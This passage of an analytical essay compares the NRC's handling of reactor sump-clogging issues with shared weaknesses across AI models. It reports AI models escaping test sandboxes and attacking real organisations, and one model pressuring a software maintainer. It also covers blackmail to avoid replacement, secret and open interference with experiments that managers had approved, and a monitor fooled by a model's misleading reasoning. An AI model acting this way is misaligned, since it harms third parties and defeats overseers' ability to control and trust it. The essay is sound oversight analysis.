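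Since January 2015 the programme has had three stages. In screening, the staff decide whether a proposal belongs in the programme. In assessment, they study its risk and possible solutions, and the NRC formally declares it a generic issue only at the end of this stage. In regulatory office implementation, the office responsible for the plants carries out the solution. The NRC shows the progress of issues in this last stage on a public web page, so the public can again follow an issue after the NRC has decided what to do about it.

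## Blocked pump screens, an issue closed and then reopened

In October 1985 the NRC closed A-43, one of its original 17 unresolved safety issues, without requiring changes at any operating plant. The issue was whether debris could cut off the water supply to the emergency cooling pumps. Eleven years later the NRC opened a new issue on the same danger in pressurized water reactors, which it didn't close until 2019.

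### How a screen can starve a pump

After a large pipe break in a PWR, the emergency pumps first draw clean water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to water that has collected on the containment floor and drained into a pit called the sump. That water goes through the core, runs out of the break and returns to the sump. A screen around the pit keeps out objects that could damage the pumps or clog narrow passages. A BWR's pumps draw water from the containment's pool through strainers that do the same job.

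The NRC's *Knowledge Base for the Effect of Debris* (2003) explains that the pipe break produces the debris. Steam and water rush out of the pipe, tearing insulation off nearby equipment and dislodging paint and concrete dust. Water from the break and the containment sprays washes some of this onto the screens. The same accident that requires the pumps can therefore disable them, and spare pumps are little help if they draw through clogged screens too.

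A pump needs enough pressure at its inlet to keep the water from boiling there. If bubbles form, the flow falters and the pump can fail. Engineers express this pressure as the height of a column of water and call it net positive suction head:

available head = height of water above the pump + pressure term − losses in the pipes and screen

The pressure term is the containment pressure minus the pressure at which the water would boil, converted into feet of water. Suppose, as an invented example, that the water stands 20 feet above the pump, the pressure term is zero, the pipes use up 3 feet and the pump needs 15. The screen can then use up no more than 2 feet:

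20 − 3 − 15 = 2 feet

| Condition of the screen | Loss at the screen | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 feet | 1.9 feet |
| Half covered, half clear | 0.4 feet | 1.6 feet |
| Covered by a dense mat of fibre | 5 feet | −3.0 feet |

Covering half the screen doubles the speed of the water through the other half, which roughly quadruples the loss, but the pump still has plenty of margin. A mat over the whole screen is much worse because all the water has to pass through the mat. This mattered because the NRC's guidance had let owners assume debris would cover only half the screen.

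Some PWR screens stick out above the water and have a different limit. Only the pressure from the pool's depth pushes water through them, so the pump fails once the head loss exceeds about half that depth. In a pool 3 feet deep, the limit would be 1.5 feet.

### Closed in 1985

Suction head was the first item on the list of resolved problems that the ACRS sent to the AEC in 1972. It counted as resolved because Safety Guide 1 covered it. In January 1979, the NRC declared A-43 an unresolved safety issue. In February, its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, explained the danger from torn insulation in a letter to President Carter, which Lochbaum (2003) quotes at length in *Regulatory Malpractice*. According to Major, when the ACRS returned to the subject that September, it asked about vortexes, which can draw air into a pump.

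The staff studied the problem for more than six years. *Containment Emergency Sump Performance* (Serkiz, 1985) reported their technical findings. Air was less of a problem than they had feared, since pumps lost little performance if air made up less than 2 percent of the flow. Debris was more of a concern, because water moving at only 0.2 to 0.5 feet per second could carry shredded insulation. A jet from a broken pipe severely damaged insulation within three pipe diameters and did some damage out to about seven, which is 17.5 feet for a pipe 30 inches wide.

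The staff decided that it was inadequate to assume the screens would be half covered, and that the danger depended on each plant's insulation and layout. They had earlier proposed applying new requirements to every operating reactor, but the final cost-benefit analysis, which included the cost of replacing insulation, didn't support doing so. The NRC applied its revised guide to future plants. It sent existing plants a letter about the danger and recommended that they use the guide when they changed their insulation.

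Lochbaum points out that the staff had calculated chances of sump failure ranging from three in a million to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and had written that ignoring the results for operating plants was "not acceptable". He asks how the NRC could dismiss a danger that varied from plant to plant without examining any of them.

This is a strong objection. No single fix suited every plant, so the NRC had good reason not to order the same new screen everywhere, but it could still have ordered every owner to do the same analysis. An analysis would have cost much less than new insulation, and the staff expected some plants to need nothing more.

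### Barsebäck and the boiling-water reactors

Strainers were already clogging in 1988 and 1989 at Grand Gulf, a BWR in Mississippi, where pressure at the pump inlets fell below the acceptable level during tests.

On 28 July 1992 a safety valve opened by mistake while operators were starting Barsebäck 2, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden. The escaping steam stripped mineral wool from nearby pipes, and water carried the wool into the containment pool. It clogged the strainers, and the pumps began to draw bubbles. More wool reached the strainers than the methods developed for A-43 had predicted.

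The Barsebäck event was close to a full-scale test, with a real steam jet, insulation and working pumps. But it was one event at one plant, and many PWRs had different insulation and more distance between the pipes and the sump. Further evidence soon came from American BWRs. At Perry, in Ohio, debris deformed the strainers. Workers replaced them and cleaned the pool, but the new strainers clogged too, and in a test the pressure at the pump inlet dropped to zero. At Limerick, in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened in 1995 while the reactor was at full power, and a thin mat of fibre and sludge on a strainer made the pump's flow unsteady. Workers later removed about 635 kilograms of debris from the pool.

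The events at Perry and Limerick showed that fibres on a strainer act as a filter and trap rust, dirt and other particles that would otherwise pass through, which neither the NRC nor industry had recognised. The older formulas therefore underestimated the pressure loss from a mixture of fibre and particles. A thin mat can even be worse than a thicker one that holds the same amount of dirt, because the particles pack more tightly and leave fewer gaps for water. One cubic foot of insulation fibre is enough to cover a 100-square-foot screen with a mat about an eighth of an inch thick.

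In 1995 a study of one BWR found a high probability that debris from a large break would use up the pumps' margin, possibly in less than ten minutes. The NRC had already asked BWR owners to prepare other water supplies and train their operators to use them. The owners' group estimated that operators would have 25 to 35 minutes to switch to those supplies. So the pumps might fail before the operators acted, but the operators would probably still have time to save the core.

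In May 1996 the NRC asked BWR owners for a permanent solution and suggested much larger strainers, self-cleaning strainers, or a way to flush off debris. It wanted the work done by the end of each plant's first refuelling shutdown that started after 1 January 1997. The owners chose large strainers, and the NRC finished its review in 2001.

### The pressurized-water reactors wait

The same discoveries raised the question of whether pump screens in PWRs could clog too, and in September 1996 the NRC opened generic issue 191 (GSI-191). The NRC's *Issue 191* gives its history. The staff gave the issue high priority in 1998, and in July 2001 a contractor, Los Alamos National Laboratory, finished calculations for 69 models representing the country's PWRs. About half of the models were "very likely" to lose their emergency pumps to clogged screens after a small, medium or large break.

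A briefing from NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, draws on the same calculations. At 19 plants, less than a tenth of the fibre from even a small break would be enough to clog the screens, and at 31 plants, less than a tenth of the particles would clog them.

Darby, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *GSI-191*, estimated what this did to the risk of core damage. Without clogging, the average chance was 3.3 in a million per reactor-year. With clogging, it was 150 in a million, about 45 times as high (Lochbaum calls it a factor of 100). For 69 reactors, that is the difference between one expected accident in about 4,400 years and one in about 97:

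69 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.01 per year

The models were too rough to show which plants were in danger, because Los Alamos had very little information about individual plants and filled the gaps with general assumptions. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About PWR Sump Performance* describes the result as a plausible concern that required a closer look at each plant. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but the NRC had reached much the same conclusion in 1985.

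In June 2003 the NRC asked PWR owners either to confirm that they met the emergency cooling rule or to describe their temporary precautions. All of them described precautions. In September 2004 the NRC sent them Generic Letter 2004-02, *Potential Impact of Debris Blockage on Emergency Sump Recirculation at Pressurized-Water Reactors*, which required each owner to evaluate its sump and give a schedule for the work. The owners committed to changing the screens at all but three plants, where they had recently done so.

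A larger screen helps in two ways, because the same debris forms a thinner mat and the water moves through it more slowly. At low speeds the loss is roughly proportional to both thickness and speed. If a screen is 20 times as large, the loss falls to:

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

The real improvement is smaller if the thinner mat packs more densely.

### Chemical deposits and fibre in the core

While owners were planning their new screens, the NRC and industry tested what happens when debris sits in the hot, chemically treated water of a sump. By August 2005 they had found that dissolved materials could form solid deposits. For example, calcium, which can come from insulation, could combine with phosphate from a chemical that some plants use to control the water's acidity. Deposits that settle in a mat of fibre can block the remaining gaps. The A-43 research hadn't covered this, so an owner could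 have followed the 1985 guidance correctly and still chosen too small a screen.

The new work slowed the programme. The NRC moved the deadline for owners' fuller answers to the end of 2007 and then to February 2008, and most of those answers left questions unresolved. Some owners relied on a manufacturer's tests to claim that a break would produce less debris. In March 2010 the NRC rejected those tests, and industry had to run new ones.

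A month later industry representatives asked the commissioners to close the issue. They argued that plants would probably detect a leak before a large pipe broke. The staff refused to accept this as a solution, although they had used the same argument to justify letting the plants run in the meantime. The two positions are consistent if the argument only has to cover a limited period, but by 2010 that period had lasted 14 years.

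The last problem was fibre fine enough to pass through the screens and collect in the fuel. In 1985 the staff had concluded that such debris wouldn't seriously harm the pumps. The Los Alamos work on GSI-191 didn't cover the core. In 2012 the NRC offered owners three ways to close the issue. The simplest was to show that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly. For a core of 193 assemblies, common in large Westinghouse plants, that is less than 2.9 kilograms in total. Owners with more fibre could do further tests or argue from the probability of an accident.

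Nineteen reactors qualified under the 15-gram limit, starting with the two at Catawba in December 2013 and ending with four at Braidwood and Byron in May 2016. The NRC closed the general issue in July 2019 (NRC, *Closure of Generic Issue GI-191*, 2019) because all the affected plants had installed larger strainers. At about that time, it still listed the effects of fibre in the core as an open issue at 20 reactors that weren't due to shut down.

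Palisades, in Michigan, has had one of the longest delays. In February 2017 the NRC excused it from further work because its owner planned to close it in October 2018, but it ran until May 2022. A new owner, Holtec, decided to restart it and in October 2024 had to discuss with the NRC a new plan for closing the sump issue. Holtec's *Historic First* (2025) announced that the plant had returned to operations status that August, but an NRC review from 2026 describes it as still undergoing modifications for the restart.

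### Was it acceptable to wait?

In *No Undue Risk*, Lochbaum (2014) mocks the NRC for leaving a "high priority" problem unresolved at many reactors after "a mere 18 years". The problem had been ranked high priority for only 16 years, but he is right about the delay.

His better argument, from 2003, compares the NRC's handling of the sumps with its handling of Maine Yankee. In December 1995 an anonymous letter claimed that someone had manipulated the plant's emergency cooling calculations. A month later, before confirming the claim, the NRC ordered the owner to cut the reactor's maximum heat output from 2,700 to 2,440 megawatts. The Los Alamos results cast similar doubt on dozens of plants, but the NRC didn't order any of them to reduce output.

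The NRC had several reasons for letting the plants run. A large break was very unlikely. Smaller breaks would produce less debris and need less water, and operators might be able to shut the plant down safely before the pumps had to draw water from the sump. The largest pipes were also tough enough that they would probably leak before they broke.

The risk study partly undermined the first reason, because most of the added risk came from small and very small breaks, which are more common. The NRC replied that operators could do a lot to prevent core damage in those accidents. Its case therefore depended heavily on the operators, but at Three Mile Island, operators facing a small loss of coolant had cut back the emergency cooling. Better procedures made the NRC's position more reasonable, but it didn't ask PWR owners for a full set of precautions until 2003. It had made a similar request to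 BWR owners in 1994.

The delay did have one benefit. If every PWR owner had installed new screens in 1997, they would have sized them without knowing about chemical deposits, and some might have had to replace them again. This is a good reason to take time over the final design, but not to delay temporary precautions.

### When to reopen a closed issue

A fixed schedule for reviewing old issues wouldn't have helped much. A review ten years after the 1985 closure would have come three years after Barsebäck. Reviewers may also ask the wrong questions, as the committee did in 1979 when it asked about vortexes but not debris.

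A rule based on the reasons for closure would have worked better. When the NRC closed A-43, it could have listed the main assumptions behind the decision, such as how much insulation a jet would strip off and how much of it would reach a strainer. Any test or event that contradicted one of them would trigger a short review for every type of reactor the issue covered. A-43 covered both BWRs and PWRs, so the Barsebäck event would have reopened it for PWRs in 1992, four years before GSI-191. PWR operators could have had their precautions by about 1994.

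The clogging at Grand Gulf might have triggered a review even earlier, but this is less certain because no pipe had broken there and the staff could have treated it as a housekeeping problem. The rule also wouldn't have revealed the chemical deposits, which nobody knew about until the later tests. Applying it would take work, since the NRC had hundreds of closed issues and many odd events would turn out not to matter. The first step should therefore be a short review, not a new research programme.

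The NRC could also have made the 1985 closure conditional on an analysis of each plant. This might have found risks like those at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, which Los Alamos had rated among the PWRs least likely to have the problem. When the plant's owner examined it in detail, the owner found that insulation fibres, unsuitable paint and other debris could clog the sump screen, and installed a larger one.

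## Weaknesses that several AI models share

Pump screens were a danger at dozens of plants partly because engineers everywhere had relied on the same incomplete formulas. AI models from different companies can similarly share a weakness because their developers may hire the same supplier, rely on the same test, train their models in similar ways, or lack the answer to the same scientific question. The cause affects who can fix the problem and how quickly. A supplier can correct its own mistake in days, but answering a question that the whole field has not solved takes longer.

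### What a review of one model covers

Most of these models are language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. A developer can give a model tools, such as access to a computer's command line, and let it work through a long task by itself. Developers call such a system an agent.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual checks on a new model. Testers send it harmful requests and see whether it refuses. "Red teams" try to get around its safeguards, for example with role-play or repeated questions. Companies do much of this testing themselves.

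Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also addresses misalignment, the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. The report makes eight main claims about why catastrophic harm is unlikely, and supports one of them with Anthropic's experience of its earlier Claude models. This is reasonable evidence about Claude, but it would be weaker if all the models, old and new, shared a fault that Anthropic's tests couldn't detect.

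Outsiders check some of this work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's argument. The reviewers wrote it for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, promised four outside groups more access. That access can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees one of the groups, Apollo Research, can speak to.

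Better access would help the assessors find faults in OpenAI's models, but it wouldn't show whether Google's models had the same ones. METR also has an agreement to investigate incidents at Anthropic, so its staff might notice a problem at both companies, although each agreement covers only one developer.

### Four developers and one contractor

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations on three occasions.

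All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, and in September it confirmed that Irregular had built all four tests. ComplexDiscovery also connects Irregular with an incident at Meta and with an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's case was the last to become public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May.

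Anthropic's tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company.

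Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a "single evaluation scenario". This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's cases include one from January and others from as early as April. The common fault was probably the open internet connection, and the unlucky choice of name explains only some of the cases.

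The problem was hard to notice because it was rare. Irregular says that it occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose the rate was exactly one in 10,000, and that each developer checked 1,000 randomly chosen runs. The chance of finding at least one case would be:

one developer: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10 percent

four developers together: 1 − 0.9999^4,000 ≈ 33 percent

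Pooling the records helps here because the developers shared a test environment. It would help much less with a fault in only one company's model. Developers can also use AI to search far more records, but Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs, including the one from January. The company later extended its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Irregular told the developers about the issue in late July. Anthropic announced its cases on 30 July, but Google didn't confirm its own until 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). For seven weeks, the public heard about failures that seemed unrelated. The NRC had similarly filed stuck valves at several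 plants under "Valve Malfunctions" before Three Mile Island.

### Was it the contractor or the models?

Constantin argues that one badly configured test is a matter of managing a supplier, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would have been a matter of what the models can do. In July, Anthropic similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it changed its mind in September after studying the records more closely.

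The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why some of them continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran it from points in the original record and made the internet look more obviously real, it usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

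A third Claude model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This looked encouraging in July, but when researchers re-ran the case, the model continued the attack in most of the runs. Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time. The reports on Google's case include no re-runs like Anthropic's, so it is hard to know whether Gemini would stop reliably.

Anthropic's second account is more convincing than its first, because it rests on experiments and makes the company's own product look worse. It means the incidents had two causes: the open internet connection and the way the models behaved when a test went wrong. Irregular could close the connection for every customer at once, but each developer had to find out how its own models behaved.

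Irregular also did not cause every incident that summer. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models found their own way out of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in a July test that also led to attacks on real targets. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the common failure was that "they weren't being monitored".

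A later case supports him. In October, another testing company, Trajectory Labs, was evaluating agents when they probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers to a test. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, says that Trajectory admitted in its own report to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely's account is second-hand, but it suggests that fixing Irregular's tests wouldn't have been enough.

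### The same faulty test

Developers also compare their models on the same public tests, called benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to repair faults from real software, and automatic checks test the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least 59.4 percent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions.

The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems made up 27.6 percent of the set, which therefore has 500. The number with confirmed faults is about:

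0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 problems, or 16 percent of 500

About one in six problems was faulty, even if the other 418 were sound, so a score well above 84 percent would need explaining. The model might have happened to write the particular solutions that the checks accepted, or it might have been trained on them. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

Bad checks lower scores, and leaked answers raise them. Each effect can differ in size between models, so nobody can correct the old scores by adding a fixed number of points.

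Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and addressed them in a June 2026 correction. When an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly loses credit, so the error may make all the models look less capable without changing their ranking. This matters little to a customer choosing between two models, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether models in general have become capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

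One correction to a shared benchmark improves the measurement of every model tested on it, much as one change to the ASME code applied to vessels at many plants. But a developer reviewing its own model has little reason to suspect the benchmark if competitors' models fail the same problems.

### Similar training and similar mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping text and use many of the same methods, which could lead models from different companies to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) looks for these shared mistakes using results from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants.

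On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. But larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

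This is strong evidence that models' mistakes aren't independent, but weaker evidence that training is the reason. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models could pick the same ones even if they were trained differently. A faulty answer key could also contribute, because models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. The study measured ordinary errors, which may have little to do with whether models behave dangerously.

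Correlated errors matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. If both tend to misread the same evidence, the check adds less protection than one would expect from their separate error rates, as with two scram channels whose relays have the same defect. METR's investigators relied on AI in this way when they studied the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident.

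Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers for dangerous behaviour. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer.

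The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these numbers don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Some models may also have treated the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. Still, the study showed that several companies' safety training had failed in the same situation, which no company could have learned by testing only its own models.

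A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested models from six developers in new simulations and found much less uniform behaviour. In one simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the model interfered with the experiment secretly, and how often it interfered without permission but told the team. The table shows the results for six of the models.

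| Model | Developer | Secret interference | Open interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

All 12 models interfered at least twice, so models from every developer in the study showed a tendency to override instructions. Secret interference is more dangerous because the team can't respond to it, and almost all of it came from one model.

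The researchers warn against using these results to rank models. They had developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have brought out the same behaviour in other models. Twenty runs is also a small number. A model that interfered secretly one time in ten would have about a 12 percent chance of showing no such case:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

In 12 of its 20 runs, more than for any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly explain the result.

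None of these studies traced the behaviour to particular training data or methods. Anthropic tried to trace Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, but found no single cause, although more training on good behaviour reduced the habit in tests. Similar training is therefore a plausible cause of shared weaknesses, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about Irregular's internet connection.

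### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read these steps and perhaps notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They argued that models need to write down their steps to solve some hard problems, so a complicated harmful plan would often appear in the text. They also thought developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only the final result, the text may drift from ordinary language. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to leave it out. Future models might also reason in a form other than text.

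The researchers asked developers to measure how well overseers could monitor models' written reasoning, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models. They didn't claim that the reasoning was a complete or accurate record of what happened inside a model. Every developer that relies on reading it needs to know how accurate it is, and testing one model before release can't establish that for future models. Thermal shock was a similar problem for the committee in 1972, when everyone was waiting for data on irradiated steel.

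Anthropic's September report provides some of the missing evidence. The company had built monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and it tested them on the records of the Irregular incidents. The monitors caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had written so persuasively about being in a simulation that the monitor accepted the claim.

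The text in that case was readable but misleading. When researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, it was also more likely to write that it might have caused harm. In July, Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake as the monitor when they described what Claude "believed" based on what it wrote. In September they said their claims had been too strong.

This is one incident involving one developer's monitors, so it doesn't show how often such monitoring fails. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block a model's actions while it is working, did better and reliably caught the behaviour in the same records. But the case shows that developers can't assume a model's reasoning is reliable just because it is written in clear English.

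Apollo Research has begun to examine the same question at OpenAI, where a team of six will work for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Apollo will assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight "would be detectable". Other developers may be able to reuse Apollo's methods, but its conclusion will apply to OpenAI's models.

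### How much the models differ

There is also good evidence against treating all models as alike. AISI ran its July 2026 test with seven models and 122 attempts at two simulated networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of the attempts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. If those runs are all among the 122, the comparison is:

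| Models | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| The other six models | 79 | 1 | 1 percent |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer. The attempt failed. Anthropic later restarted several models from one point in the record of that run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of its restarts, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

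The restarts are a fairer comparison than the original test because each model faced the same situation. In the original test, a less capable model might have behaved well only because it never got far enough to do harm. But the restarts began partway through a run by Mythos 5, and the earlier steps in that run may have suited Mythos 5 better than the other models.

Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. In a simulation based on the Irregular incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent. In September, AISI found that the newer of two OpenAI models did worse. With some safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack outside its task in 29.2 percent of fully simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web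 reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

A developer can't rely on a competitor's results, or even on those of its own previous model, so reviews of single models are still the right way to find out how often a particular model misbehaves. Anthropic's November review of Mythos 5.2 included a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in public software registries, as Mythos 5 had done in the Irregular test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, lists that section among the review's contents.

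But models from more than one company behave this way. Other models carried out similar attacks in AISI's simulations, and every developer in the summer study had at least one model that overrode its instructions. Reactors also had both shared dangers and individual differences. A failed scram threatened both PWRs and BWRs, but the 1984 rule required different equipment depending on who had made the reactor.

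## Ways to handle shared AI problems outside the review of single models

In 1984 one agency could require new shutdown equipment at every power reactor in the United States. Nobody has that authority over AI models, but by December 2026 several governments and industry groups could each do part of the job. They differ in who can raise a shared problem, who has to find an answer, and who can make developers act on it.

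### The European Union

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

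One group of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The second group had little to do with dangerous behaviour, but it shows that the AI Office can put the same question to much of an industry at once, as the NRC did about pump screens in 2004. An important limit is that the AI Office uses the requests to check whether companies are complying with the Act. A company could comply fully and still have a shared problem if the rules don't cover it.

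The EU's new scientific panel could look for such gaps. Its 60 independent experts serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office on matters such as systemic risks and testing methods, according to *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (The Brussels Times). *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) explains that they will also watch for risks that aren't yet apparent. These duties make the panel the closest existing equivalent of the ACRS.

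Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, worries about how the Commission has to choose the members. Each EU country normally gets at least one seat, and 48 of the 60 seats go to people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. He would prefer people who have tested advanced models themselves. ACRS history supports him, because Epler's warning about failed scrams came from detailed knowledge of how protection systems work.

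Outsiders can also report suspected breaches of the Act through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. After an incident, the developers of the riskiest models and the companies that build AI systems have to investigate. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that nothing specifically requires the companies that build the systems to report their findings. Two of them could trace their incidents to the same supplier without anyone connecting the cases.

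### American laws and promises

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Members of the public can also report these incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

The California law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The incidents in Irregular's tests hurt nobody, so they probably didn't qualify. From 2027 the state office must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the reports. This summary can show that incidents are becoming more common, but if it doesn't name the contractor, readers can't see that four developers used the same one.

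The federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, but the companies have said they will meet regularly to agree on standards.

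On 3 December officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These steps will mostly improve the review of single companies. If each company hires a different auditor, no auditor will see the same fault at two companies. Only the meetings on standards deal with the industry as a whole.

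Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

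The task force has already dealt with one case. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton says the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This was a sensible first step, but it involved only one developer. To treat the case as a possible shared problem, the government would have had to ask the other developers to search their records for similar incidents.

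Clayton wants the government to be the "cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory reporting, but he also doesn't want to hold developers back. Congress gave the AEC a similar pair of jobs in 1954, and the AEC then kept its advisers' doubts about the Lake Erie reactor from the public.

### Industry and government testers

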